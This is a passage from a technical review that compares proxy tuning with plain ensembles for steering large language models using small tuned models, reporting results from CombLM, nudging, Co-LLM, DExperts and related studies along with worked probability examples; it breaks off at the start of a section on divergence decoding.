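The main early evidence that ensembles are enough comes from "CombLM". Ormazabal and colleagues used OPT-30B, an openly available model, as L and fine-tuned OPT-1.3B separately on Amazon reviews, emails from the energy company Enron, and American court opinions. They measured perplexity on 1,000 held-out passages from each source and used another 1,000 to fit the learned weightings. All the combinations in this table average probabilities without subtracting anything.

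| | Amazon reviews | Enron emails | Court opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model alone | 20.37 | 5.53 | 6.50 |
| Guide alone | 17.00 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| Equal average | 15.88 | 3.47 | 4.92 |
| One fixed weight, learned | 15.80 | 3.27 | 4.84 |
| Weight set from each model's uncertainty | 15.50 | 3.24 | 4.78 |
| Weight set from both full distributions | 15.36 | 3.27 | 4.79 |
| Better model chosen at every token | 12.59 | 2.89 | 4.12 |

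The equal average beats both models on reviews and court opinions but loses to the guide on the Enron emails. The guide is so much better than L on those emails that giving L half the weight increases log loss slightly, by about 0.05. Learning a single weight instead is enough to do slightly better than the guide.

No real system could match the last row, because that would require knowing the next token in advance. The equal average has a log loss 0.18 to 0.23 higher, well below the gap of 0.69 that the first bound allows. The uncertainty-based weighting comes closer, and it worked almost as well on the reviews when Ormazabal and colleagues fitted it on only 100 passages.

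Another test used The Pile, a collection of text much broader than the reviews the guide was tuned on. The guide had a perplexity of 19.78 and L had 6.82. Averaging the two equally gave 7.72, much closer to the perplexity of L, the better model.

These results measure how well the models predict existing text. Better prediction does not guarantee better answers, so Ormazabal and colleagues also tested translation between English and German and between English and Czech. They tuned the small model on about 2.5 million sentence pairs and put three worked examples in each prompt. On BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality (higher is better), the two models alone averaged 53.4 and 53.6. Averaging the two with equal weight scored 56.6 and beat both models in all four directions. The best learned weighting added only 0.15 points.

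The control then replaced the tuned small model with its untuned version, which alone had a perplexity of 26.03 on the Amazon reviews. Averaging it with L gave 21.12, worse than L alone. Even the best learned weighting reached only 20.26, compared with about 15.4 with the tuned small model. Ormazabal and colleagues conclude that their gains do not come merely from having two models. The gains depend on tuning the small model, and the method achieves them without subtracting another model.

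Ormazabal and colleagues did not test L + G − S, so the control doesn't show whether subtracting the untuned model would have improved on the 15.88 that the equal average reached with the guide. Their tasks also suit ensembles, because L can already predict reviews and emails reasonably well, and the translation prompts include worked examples that show the form of the answer. Subtraction should help most where L strongly favours the wrong kind of response, as a pretrained model often does when given a bare instruction, and these experiments contain few such cases.

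### How the size of the large model matters

In *Memory Decoder*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a second test with a wider range of model sizes. As a baseline for their method, they tuned GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on Wikipedia articles and interpolated its predictions with those of untuned GPT-2 models. The tuned model alone had a perplexity of 14.76.

| Untuned partner | Partner alone | Combined with the guide | Partner tuned directly |
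|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 24.89 | 15.95 | 14.76 |
| GPT-2 medium | 18.29 | 14.26 | 12.78 |
| GPT-2 large | 15.80 | 13.13 | 11.10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 14.39 | 12.30 | 10.16 |

With GPT-2 XL as the large model, the two models score 14.39 and 14.76 alone, and 12.30 when combined without a contrast term. The combination gives about half of the improvement that comes from tuning GPT-2 XL directly.

The first row is a real example of the case where L and S are the same model. Proxy tuning would return the guide exactly, with a perplexity of 14.76. Blending the guide with its own untuned version gives 15.95, so the subtraction would help here. But putting all the weight on the guide would also have given 14.76, so the interpolation weight was a poor choice for this pair. As the partner grows, the ensemble's perplexity goes from 1.19 above the guide's to 2.46 below it.

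Cao and colleagues' own method also subtracts nothing. They train the small model partly to imitate a system that looks up similar passages in a database, and then average its probabilities with those of a larger model. Adding a half-billion-parameter model trained this way lowered the perplexity of Qwen2.5-72B from 5.85 to 3.46, averaged over medical, financial and legal text. Most of this gain comes from the small model, which reached 4.06 when combined with an untuned Qwen2.5 model of only half a billion parameters.

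### How subtraction can magnify small errors

Another argument for plain ensembles is that subtraction can do harm. Subtracting S means dividing by p_S, so a token with almost no probability under S can win even when it has low probability under both L and G. In this invented example, L and G both give the right token the highest probability.

| | Good token | Bad token |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model L | 98% | 2% |
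| Guide G | 99% | 1% |
| Small untuned model S | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Proxy tuning, L + G − S | 33% | 67% |
| Logit ensemble, L + G | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| Probability ensemble | 98.5% | 1.5% |

For the bad token, proxy tuning multiplies 0.02 by 0.01 and divides by 0.0001, which gives 2. For the good token, the same calculation gives 0.97. After rescaling, the bad token has a probability of 67%, so even greedy decoding picks it. The loss on the good token is 1.12, compared with 0.01 for the guide alone. This increase is well above log 2 (about 0.69), the most that averaging the probabilities could add.

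The result depends heavily on the probability S assigns to the bad token. If S assigned it 0.1% instead of 0.01%, proxy tuning would assign it 17% instead of 67%. But if the token's true frequency were 0.1%, assigning it 0.01% would raise S's average log loss by only about 0.0014. Pretraining minimises log loss, so it does little to correct such errors.

The same arithmetic sometimes does what a user wants. If tuning really made a token a hundred times more likely, proxy tuning should raise that token's probability sharply, as it did with the four hash signs in Liu and colleagues' maths experiment. But the formula cannot distinguish a real change from an estimation error that produces the same ratio.

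The filter that Mitchell and colleagues tested was meant to limit such inflated scores. It finds the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 95% of the guide's probability, and multiplies the guide's probabilities by p_L/p_S only inside that set. Tokens outside the set keep the guide's probability before rescaling. In the example above, the set contains only the good token, and the bad token's share falls from 67% to about 1%.

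As the previous section noted, the 95% setting barely reduced factual errors, and stricter settings increased them. If inflated tokens were a common source of errors, the 95% setting should have helped more.

But the filter removes L together with S for the tokens it affects. At 90% and 80%, it discards the large model's predictions for more of the plausible alternatives, which could explain why errors rose. The ablation therefore suggests that inflated tokens were not a major problem for these Llama-2 models, but it does not show what would happen if only the contrast term were removed.

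### Recent systems that add without subtracting

Researchers still build systems that combine models using only positive weights. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), ensembles defined over whole responses instead of single tokens were consistently more accurate than the best individual model.

*DLLG* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several specialised models by taking a weighted sum of their logits. At every token, a small network sets each model's weight between zero and one, based on the models' internal states. The network learns from examples labelled with whether each model solved the whole problem. In one experiment, the specialists were three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one for general use, one for mathematics and one for code.

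Over eight maths, reasoning and coding benchmarks, the best single model averaged 41.0%. Plain averaging raised this to 46.6%, but another simple method, a router that picked one model for each question, scored 48.3%. The learned weights scored 49.6%. Plain averaging did worse because equal weights let weaker models pull down a much stronger one, as with the Enron emails. On a set of hard maths problems, the maths model alone scored 52.7%, the learned weights 51.8% and plain averaging 45.1%.

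*DLLG* shows that models with different skills can be combined without a subtraction. It is weaker evidence about proxy tuning, because its models are the same size and have all already learned to follow instructions. None of them corresponds to proxy tuning's large base model, which has the knowledge but answers in the wrong form.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, come closer to proxy tuning's setting, with a 7B model that steers a 70B one. Their small model, R, learns from pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. Training raises the total log probability that R gives to the better response compared with the worse one. During generation, the method draws the next token from

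p(x) ∝ p_L(x) · p_R(x)^(1/β)

where β controls how strongly R steers. With β set to one, this is the summed logit ensemble. The method can also multiply in several such models, one for each preference, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *UniARM* (2026) works towards a single unified model for several preferences.

Xu and colleagues tested steering on Tulu 2, a family of open models that already follow instructions. They compared the steered 70B model with one tuned directly with DPO, a standard method that also learns from preferences between pairs of responses. Measured by win rate against the 7B Tulu 2 model, steering closed more than 70% of the gap between the ordinary 70B model and the directly tuned one. Against GPT-4, it closed about half of the gap, or more than 60% after correcting for response length.

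Another of their experiments resembles the case where L and S are the same model, which should be the worst case for an ensemble. They trained R from a 7B model and then used R to steer that same 7B model. In GPT-4's judgment, the steered model beat a directly tuned version in 48% of comparisons and lost in 45%. If the usual account of double counting were complete, R's leftover copy of the original model should have weakened the result.

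This is good evidence that a method can work well without subtraction during generation. But it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the subtraction from proxy tuning, because Xu and colleagues trained R with a different loss than an ordinary guide. That loss compares a better response with a worse one. If both are equally fluent, their fluency cancels out, so training teaches R what separates them and does less to preserve qualities they share. Xu and colleagues also did not compare their method with emulated fine-tuning, which would have shown whether subtracting the original 7B model improves the results.

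### Portable Reward Tuning moves the subtraction into training

Portable Reward Tuning also adds only one small model to L, so it looks like another plain ensemble. But, as the previous section described, Chijiwa and colleagues train their reward model R so that S + R, not R alone, predicts the right token. If S already gives the right token almost all the probability, R can give every token the same score and the loss will still be low. R has to learn something only where S needs correcting. Suppose that training makes S + R produce the same predictions as an ordinary guide G. Then

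S + R = G + constant

and so

R = G − S + constant

The constant cancels in the softmax, so adding R to a large model gives exactly the output of L + G − S. Chijiwa and colleagues prove more generally that every tuned model has a reward that reproduces its predictions when added to the pretrained model.

R begins as a copy of S, so at first the sum is S + S, which counts the same pretraining twice. Training has to remove the extra copy wherever it makes the predictions worse. Portable Reward Tuning makes this correction once, during training, whereas proxy tuning removes the extra copy by running S again for every token it generates.

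A formula without a minus sign can still contain a tuning difference. For any G and S, normalizing p_G/p_S gives a valid probability distribution. Multiplying that distribution by p_L looks like an ordinary logit ensemble but produces the same output as proxy tuning. Whether a system really avoids the subtraction therefore depends on what its small model learned to predict. The guides in "CombLM" learned to predict text by themselves, so their gains support plain pooling. When Portable Reward Tuning matches emulated fine-tuning, it shows that a model can learn the difference in advance, but this is not evidence that the difference is unnecessary.

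## Direct comparisons of proxy tuning with plain ensembles

Few experiments run proxy tuning and a plain ensemble on the same models and the same questions. The fullest comparison is by Fei and colleagues, who proposed nudging, another way of combining L and G, and used the two older methods as baselines.

### Three model families and eleven datasets

The experiments paired Llama-2 70B with the 7B chat model, Gemma-2 27B with a tuned 2B model, and OLMo 7B with a tuned 1B model. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and contained no worked examples, and all decoding was greedy. A script graded the maths answers, and GPT-4o compared the other answers with reference answers. These are the percentages of correct answers on up to 200 questions per dataset.

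| Dataset | Llama-2: ensemble | Llama-2: proxy tuning | Gemma-2: ensemble | Gemma-2: proxy tuning | OLMo: ensemble | OLMo: proxy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 32.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 78.5 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 54.0 | 59.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| MultiArith (maths) | 65.6 | 69.4 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 58.3 | 47.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 46.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 65.0 | 31.5 | 34.0 |
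| ARC-Challenge (science) | 67.5 | 69.5 | 82.5 | 79.0 | 40.5 | 41.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.5 | 66.5 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 66.5 | 62.5 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 56.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 51.0 | 72.5 | 65.5 |
| Date understanding | 35.5 | 38.0 | 42.0 | 38.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Sports understanding (yes or no) | 56.0 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 51.5 | 43.0 | 46.5 |
| Coin flip | 41.0 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 32.0 | 47.5 | 56.5 |
| Last-letter concatenation | 14.7 | 22.7 | 49.3 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
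| Average | 48.0 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 61.2 | 36.9 | 36.3 |

Whether proxy tuning beats a plain ensemble depends on the model family. With Llama-2, proxy tuning does better on all eleven datasets. With Gemma-2 it does better on four, ties on one and does worse on six. With OLMo it does better on five, worse on five and ties at zero on one. Its average advantage is 5.2 points with Llama-2, −4.7 with Gemma-2 and −0.6 with OLMo, so the two methods are almost exactly level when averaged across the three families.

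Almost half of the Gemma-2 gap comes from last-letter concatenation, a puzzle in which the model must join the last letters of several words. Without it, the ensemble's lead falls from 4.7 points to 2.8. Scores on this dataset also depend on formatting. When Fei and colleagues tested the tuned Llama-3 70B on it, the model scored 2.7% because it wrote the letters as capitals, but 94% when they ignored case. The 24-point difference on this dataset with Gemma-2 could therefore partly reflect how the two methods format an answer.

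Proxy tuning's other large losses with Gemma-2 are on the two yes-or-no datasets, where it scored 51.0% and 51.5%, about what guessing would give. MMLU is the only dataset where the same method wins with all three model families. Proxy tuning leads there by 7.0, 5.5 and 2.5 points, which fits the idea that the subtraction makes the output reflect more of the large model's knowledge.

### Which gaps exceed sampling error

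With 200 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error of one score is about 3.5 points. If we treat two such scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 5 points, so a gap on a single dataset has to be roughly 10 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The true standard error of the difference is probably somewhat smaller, because both methods answered the same questions and would tend to miss the same ones.

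Only five gaps are that large. Proxy tuning leads by 10.0 points on GSM8K with Llama-2 and trails by 10.5 on MultiArith with OLMo, but both gaps only just reach the threshold, and one or two of the 33 comparisons would reach it by chance. The other three gaps are losses for proxy tuning with Gemma-2, and they are well beyond the threshold. Proxy tuning's advantage on MMLU averages 5.0 points over the three families, with a standard error of about 2.8, so it is suggestive at best.

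The averages over eleven datasets are more precise, with standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points for the difference. Proxy tuning's lead with Llama-2 and the ensemble's lead with Gemma-2 are both real, at about three and a half standard errors, and the OLMo difference is noise. Without last-letter concatenation, the Gemma-2 lead drops to two standard errors. The Llama-2 result doesn't depend on any assumption about the size of the errors, because proxy tuning won on all eleven datasets. If the methods were equally good, the chance that one of them would win all eleven is about 1 in 1,000.

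These calculations cover only the choice of questions. They cannot predict the outcome for a fourth model family, and three families with three different outcomes are a poor basis for guessing.

### Both methods beat the guide

Fei and colleagues also tested the single models, but on up to 1,000 questions per dataset instead of 200. The averages are still roughly comparable, since nudging's average differed by only 0.1 to 1.2 points between the two sets of questions.

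| | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model alone | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Guide alone | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| Ensemble | 48.0 | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Proxy tuning | 53.2 | 61.2 | 36.3 |
| Nudging | 58.0 | 70.9 | 42.0 |
| Large model, directly tuned | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |

The ensemble improves on the guide by 5.5 points with Llama-2 and by 10.2 and 5.6 points with the other two model families. Proxy tuning improves on it by 10.7, 5.5 and 5.0 points, in the same order. Pooling without subtraction therefore gives about half of proxy tuning's gain with Llama-2, and a larger gain than proxy tuning with the other two families.

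The Gemma-2 result fits poorly with the double-counting argument. Subtraction should help most when the large base model strongly favors the wrong kind of response. Gemma-2 27B looks like the clearest such case, scoring 12.4% alone and 74.4% after direct tuning, yet this is the family in which proxy tuning lost. However, a low score does not show how strongly the model favored each token, so the failures may not have been the kind that subtraction corrects.

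Nudging also combines L and G without S, and it does better than both baselines in every family, beating proxy tuning by 4.8 to 9.7 points. The large base model writes the text until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold of 30% or 40%. The guide then supplies one word, and the large model continues. In most cases, only about a tenth of the final tokens came from the guide. The comparison slightly favors nudging, because Fei and colleagues chose its thresholds for the best results and gave it a rule against repetition.

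### What else changed with the subtraction

Fei and colleagues' ensemble averages probabilities instead of adding logits, so it differs from proxy tuning in how it pools L and G as well as in omitting the subtraction. The pooling rule alone can change an answer. In the invented birthplace example where tuning taught the small model only to name a place, neither ensemble subtracts anything, yet the logit ensemble chose Paris and the probability ensemble chose Boston.

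The methods also consider different parts of the vocabulary. The ensemble takes the top five tokens from each model, because most commercial services reveal no more than that, and a token missing from one model's list gets nothing from that model. This cutoff should rarely change a greedy choice, since the token with the highest equal average is usually near the top of at least one list. Fei and colleagues' version of proxy tuning considers only tokens in the top 100 of all three models, a restriction that the original lacks and that matters more than the ensemble's cutoff. It stops a token from winning merely because S gave it a tiny probability, which was the fault behind the "NetMessage" example. It also blocks any token that tuning made common but that an untuned model still ranks below its top 100, such as an unusual formatting marker.

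Averaging probabilities may suit this task better than adding logits would, because untuned models are usually unsure where tuning matters most. Fei and colleagues compared large untuned models with their directly tuned versions and looked for positions where the tuned model's first choice was not among the untuned model's top three. At over 80% of those positions, the untuned model gave its own first choice a probability below 50%.

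An equal average of the two models' probabilities uses this automatically. Suppose the large base model gives its top token less than 50%, and the guide gives a different token at least 75%. The guide can then give the large model's top token at most 25%, so that token's two probabilities add up to less than 75%, and the guide's token wins. A logit ensemble doesn't guarantee this, because the large model can rule out the guide's token by giving it a very low probability.

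The measurement also gives some indication of how often the subtraction helps. In the first birthplace example where both ensembles failed, the large base model gave an 80% probability to answering with a year. If untuned models rarely assign such high probabilities at the positions that tuning changes, such failures should be uncommon. But this evidence comes from text that large tuned models wrote. Even uncommon failures could also matter, because one early mistake can spoil a whole answer.

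The comparison does not include a logit ensemble over the same top-100 tokens, so the Llama-2 result could mean either that subtracting S helps or that adding logits suits those models better than averaging probabilities. Likewise, the Gemma-2 result could mean either that subtracting S hurts or that averaging probabilities suits those models better.

### The cost of running the third model

In Fei and colleagues' timing test with Gemma-2 models, proxy tuning took 1.76 times as long as the ensemble. Most of the extra time came from the test's setup, which ran each model through separate API calls that each had to process the whole text again. Based on parameter counts, adding a second 2B model to a 27B and a 2B model should increase computation by only about 7%.

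A better implementation can eliminate much of the extra time that proxy tuning takes. *ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) applied the proxy tuning formula to models that reason about images, and ran the large and small models in parallel. On one maths benchmark, a 32B model steered by a pair of 7B models took 501 seconds, compared with 451 seconds for a directly tuned 32B model running alone. The same method took 19,133 seconds with the sort of code that earlier papers used.

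A commercial API may still make the subtraction impossible. With only five tokens from each model, the three lists may have none in common, which leaves no candidates for the next token in proxy tuning.

### When the large model adds little

The outcome was different with Llama-3. When Fei and colleagues nudged the untuned 70B model with the tuned 8B model, the 8B model alone often did better than the combination.

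| | Large base model (70B) | Guide alone (8B) | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.7 | 73.3 | 68.5 |
| SVAMP | 51.0 | 78.0 | 70.3 |
| MultiArith | 57.8 | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.8 | 72.7 | 72.0 |
| Date understanding | 38.5 | 56.9 | 56.1 |
| MMLU | 57.9 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| Last-letter concatenation | 34.0 | 21.3 | 42.0 |

They attribute this to Llama-3's tuning, which aimed to improve maths, coding and reasoning as well as instruction following. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the tuned 8B model scores 51.9% without worked examples, while the untuned 70B model scores 41.4% with them. When the small model is better at the task, having the large one generate most of the text can worsen results. The slight gain on MMLU suggests that the 70B model still contributes knowledge.

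Neither the ensemble nor proxy tuning was run on Llama-3, so we cannot say which would have lost more performance. An equal average would have given the weaker model half the weight. Proxy tuning would have added the difference between the untuned 70B and 8B models to the guide, which might have helped or just added noise. Developers now do much more tuning than they did for Llama-2, so results from the older families in the main comparison may be of little use in predicting how either method would do with current models.

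### Choosing the more confident model's token

A second comparison uses a cruder rule in place of an ensemble. In *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama-2 7B model to decide whether to write each token itself or leave it to the untuned 70B model, a system they call Co-LLM. Their baselines were proxy tuning and a rule that runs both models at every position and takes the more confident model's token. The scores below are percentages, and BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

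| | GSM8K | MATH | BioASQ | AlpacaEval (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model alone (70B) | 13.5 | 2.1 | 30.8 | 11.6 |
| Guide alone (7B) | 34.5 | 7.6 | 33.0 | 69.3 |
| More confident model's token | 38.0 | 8.1 | 35.6 | 64.1 |
| Co-LLM, learned switching | 45.0 | 15.1 | 36.5 | 71.9 |
| Proxy tuning | 52.5 | 17.3 | 38.1 | 72.3 |
| Large model, directly tuned | 52.5 | 11.7 | 35.5 | 78.6 |

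Proxy tuning beats the confidence rule in every column. It leads by 14.5 points on GSM8K (200 problems, about three standard errors) and by 9.2 points on MATH (750 problems, more than five standard errors). On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended instructions, the confidence rule does worse than the guide alone.

But this rule is a poor substitute for an ensemble, because it never combines evidence from the two models. In case A of the first birthplace table, both kinds of ensemble choose Paris, the strong second choice of both models. The confidence rule chooses the year, because the large base model's 60% is the highest probability in either model. The rule also treats confidence as if it meant the same thing in both models, although an untuned model can give a very high probability to a continuation that does not answer the question.

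Co-LLM's scores help separate the effect of a bad combining rule from the effect of leaving out S. Its learned switching also uses only two models and subtracts nothing, yet it closes about half of the confidence rule's deficit on GSM8K and three-quarters on MATH. The remaining deficits, 7.5 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH, are each less than two standard errors. The improvement does not seem to come from a better small model, since Co-LLM's 7B model alone scores only 33.0 on GSM8K and 6.4 on MATH. On GSM8K, the system calls the 70B model for only about a tenth of the tokens.

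Proxy tuning still has the highest score of the three combinations on all four tests, just as it scored highest in every Llama-2 comparison in Fei and colleagues' experiment. Two groups using different guides and kinds of task therefore found that proxy tuning outscored a method that subtracts nothing when the large model was Llama-2 70B, but neither group tested the logit ensemble.

Proxy tuning also beat the directly tuned 70B model on MATH and BioASQ. A method that only emulated direct tuning would not be expected to surpass it. However, Shen and colleagues tuned the 70B model with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that works on a compressed copy of the model, and full tuning might have scored higher.

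### A comparison without a large model

*Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for proxy tuning and a "logit merge" on 18 datasets. The models are three stages of one Llama-3.1 8B training run: after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after further training with reinforcement learning. Proxy tuning does better on 12 of the 18 datasets, including GSM8K (44.5 to 38.3) and NLGraph, a set of graph problems (43.8 to 25.7). It does worse on TruthfulQA (2.8 to 9.1) and on CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it should decline (7.3 to 16.7).

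This tally is weak evidence about steering a large model with a small one, because all three models have 8 billion parameters. Used alone, the final model in the run beats both combinations on 14 of the 18 datasets. It scores 56.8 on GSM8K and 29.0 on TruthfulQA.

The scores also make it unclear what the proxy tuning arm computed. With models of one size, the natural choice is to use the pretrained model as both L and S and the final model as G, which should make proxy tuning reproduce the final model exactly. But proxy tuning scored 2.8 and the final model scored 29.0, so Feng and colleagues must have assigned the three checkpoints to the formula in some other way. The result is better read as a comparison of two ways to mix checkpoints than as a test of the contrast term.

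### Changing the strength does not remove the subtraction

Several recent papers on transferring reasoning skills vary the strength α in L + α(G − S). Zhang and colleagues found that a strength of 1 worked best. Ouyang and colleagues found that accuracy on 500 maths problems stayed fairly steady for strengths between 0.3 and 1.5 and peaked at 0.5. Xiao and colleagues found improvements over the large model for most strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, followed by a decline.

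Such a sweep changes the weights on G and S together, so it cannot show what S contributes. The table gives the weight on each model's logits.

| | L | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy tuning | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Proxy tuning with strength α | 1 | α | −α |
| Logit ensemble | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *DExperts* without the guide | 1 + α | 0 | −α |

No value of α turns the second row into the third. Setting α to zero removes the guide along with the subtracted model, leaving only the large model.

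Confusing the two can also lead researchers to misread results. Xiao and colleagues plot the guide's own score as the point where α is infinite and interpret the decline at high strengths as convergence towards the guide. That would be correct for an ensemble of the form L + αG. In their formula, however, a very large α ranks tokens by G − S alone. This favours tokens that tuning made relatively more likely, even if they remain improbable under the guide itself, and the decline could equally result from favouring such tokens.

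### Keeping the subtraction and dropping the guide

The last row of the table shows the opposite ablation. In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues kept the subtracted model but replaced the guide with a second copy of the large model. All the models in the results below are versions of GPT-2 Large. The toxicity column gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. The perplexity column uses a bigger model to measure how unnatural the text from the toxicity experiment is. The last two columns give the share of positive continuations when the aim was positive text.

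| | Toxicity (lower is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) | Positive, neutral prompts | Positive, negative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 52.0% | 25.5 | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Guide alone | 46.4% | 40.6 | 79.8% | 43.8% |
| Base model with subtraction only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 60.7% | 4.4% |
| Full method | 12.8% | 32.4 | 94.5% | 36.4% |

For toxicity, subtraction without the guide achieves 84% of the full method's reduction, though the text is much less fluent. For sentiment, it achieves about a quarter of the full effect on neutral prompts and an eighth on negative ones. A model pushed away from insults can still write many acceptable things, but pushing it away from gloomy text does not push it toward cheerful text. Part of the difference may come from the settings, because Liu and colleagues used a strength of 2.0 for subtraction alone in both experiments but 3.2 for the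 full method in the sentiment experiment.

The results do not include the base model plus the guide without subtraction, so they show how well subtraction works alone but not what it adds to an ensemble. They also transfer poorly to proxy tuning, because the subtracted model was trained on toxic comments or on reviews with the unwanted sentiment.

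## Weak guides and mismatched small models as tests of the two explanations

Both explanations predict a gain when a good guide comes from the same family as the large model. They differ when the guide is weak or the small models come from another family. In the tuning-difference view, the subtraction isolates what tuning changed, so the guide can be bad at the task as long as tuning moved it in a useful direction. But S must resemble L closely enough to cancel something the two share. In the pooling view, combining useful models is enough, so a guide much worse than L should add little or do harm, while a good guide should help even if it is from another family.

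### Steering GPT-3.5 with a much weaker pair

Liu and colleagues tried to update OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly stopped in September 2021. They used 3,531 multiple-choice questions about the news from June 2022 to December 2023. To make the guide, they continued pretraining Llama-2 7B on ten articles per question, retrieved through Google. OpenAI's service returned only the top five log probabilities and could not continue a partly written answer, so the experiment covered a single token, the letter A, B, C or D.

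| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Small untuned model (Llama-2 7B) | 28.4% |
| Guide | 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 54.2% |
| GPT-3.5, proxy-tuned | 56.5% |

The gain of 2.3 points is about 80 questions, and Liu and colleagues report that it is statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Both small models are far worse than GPT-3.5, and the untuned one is barely better than guessing. The tuning-difference view easily explains why GPT-3.5 still improves. An invented question, whose correct answer is C, shows how a bad guide can help.

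| | A | B | C (correct) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model L | 24% | 44% | 30% | 2% |
| Small untuned model S | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Guide G | 50% | 16% | 24% | 10% |
| Proxy tuning, L + G − S | 15% | 27% | 56% | 2% |
| Logit ensemble, L + G | 45% | 27% | 27% | 1% |
| Probability ensemble | 37% | 30% | 27% | 6% |

Here S is biased toward A, whatever the question. The news articles raised the guide's probability for C from 10% to 24%, too little to overcome this bias. Dividing by p_S removes the bias and keeps the increase for C, so proxy tuning answers C even though L and G both get the question wrong. Both ensembles keep the bias and answer A.

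The example depends on S giving some letters much higher probabilities than others. A model can score near 25% because it always picks the same letter, or because it gives all four letters nearly equal probabilities. In the second case, subtracting S changes almost nothing, and the logit ensemble would have gained about as much as proxy tuning did. Liu and colleagues report only accuracies, which are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

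The pooling view can also reasonably explain the gain. The guide was trained on articles about events that were probably not in GPT-3.5's training data, so the two models should make different mistakes. A logit ensemble also gives more weight to whichever model is more confident. If the guide was unsure on most questions and confident on the few it had learned about, adding its scores could help despite its low accuracy. A weak model can make the results worse, as Ormazabal and colleagues found when they averaged their large model with an untuned small one, but their small model had learned nothing new.

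The experiment shows that a pair of models can improve a model that is much better than either of them. Without an ensemble control, it doesn't show that S is necessary for the improvement.

### Weak guides for reasoning

Zhang and colleagues report more cases in which the guide is worse than the model it steers. In the first five rows, L is Qwen2.5-32B. In the first three, the guide has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The AIME rows use guides of the same size trained with reinforcement learning. In the last two rows, L had already been trained to reason at length. Each score is the average percentage of correct answers over eight attempts per problem.

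| | Guide alone | Large model alone | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 |
| AMC 2023 (competition maths) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 13.3 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| AIME 2024, L already a reasoning model | 30.0 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| AIME 2025, L already a reasoning model | 23.8 | 35.0 | 37.9 |

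Steering helped in every row. The AIME gains are small. Each of those contests has only 30 problems, and a gain of 2.9 points is 7 extra correct answers in 240 attempts. The science and programming results are stronger evidence because each uses about 200 problems. On both, the guide scores at least 8 points below L, yet steering adds 5 or 6 points. An equal-weight ensemble of such unequal models might well lose accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

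One of their ablations tests more directly whether the guide's own ability matters. They trained the 1.5B guide further in several ways, kept the same S, and measured how well each version steered Qwen2.5-32B on AMC 2023. Zhang and colleagues report that training the guide on the large model's correct solutions made it a better reasoner by itself. But steering with it scored 44.7%, compared with 62.2% for the original guide and 57.2% for the large model alone. Training the guide on its own correct solutions also made it stronger, and steering with that version scored 55.6%.

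This fits poorly with the pooling view, which predicts that a stronger guide will be a better partner. The view also predicts that a guide trained to resemble L will help less, since the two would share more mistakes, but it doesn't predict a fall of 12.5 points below L.

The subtraction may have caused the fall. If training made the guide's predictions identical to the large model's, proxy tuning would compute L + L − S, which exaggerates every difference between L and S. A logit ensemble would compute L + L, which has the same top choices as L. However, AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, so 12.5 points is 5 problems, and the extra training could also have made the guide unstable in ways that its own score did not reflect.

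### Trigram models that cannot write

A more extreme test uses small models that could not do the task at all. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) wanted to make a language model behave as if it had never been trained on certain text. Their motive came from finance, where a model's stock predictions look too accurate when tested on past data if the model was trained on text about what happened next. Retraining the model without the later data would solve this, but it costs too much.

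Their method, divergence decoding, uses two small models. One, F, learns from the text to forget, and the other, K, learns from text to keep. The next token then comes from

softmax(L + α(K − F))

A second version leaves L's scores alone but bans the *k* tokens that F favours most strongly relative to K.

Merchant and Levy tested this on news articles from MUSE, a benchmark that compares a model after unlearning with one retrained without the articles. They used either a pair of 1.3-billion-parameter Llama models or a pair of trigram models. A trigram model uses only the two preceding tokens and scores the next one by how often the three appeared together in its training text, falling back on shorter sequences when it has no match. They searched for the best α between 0.5 and 1.5 for the Llama pair and between 5 and 30 for the trigram pair.

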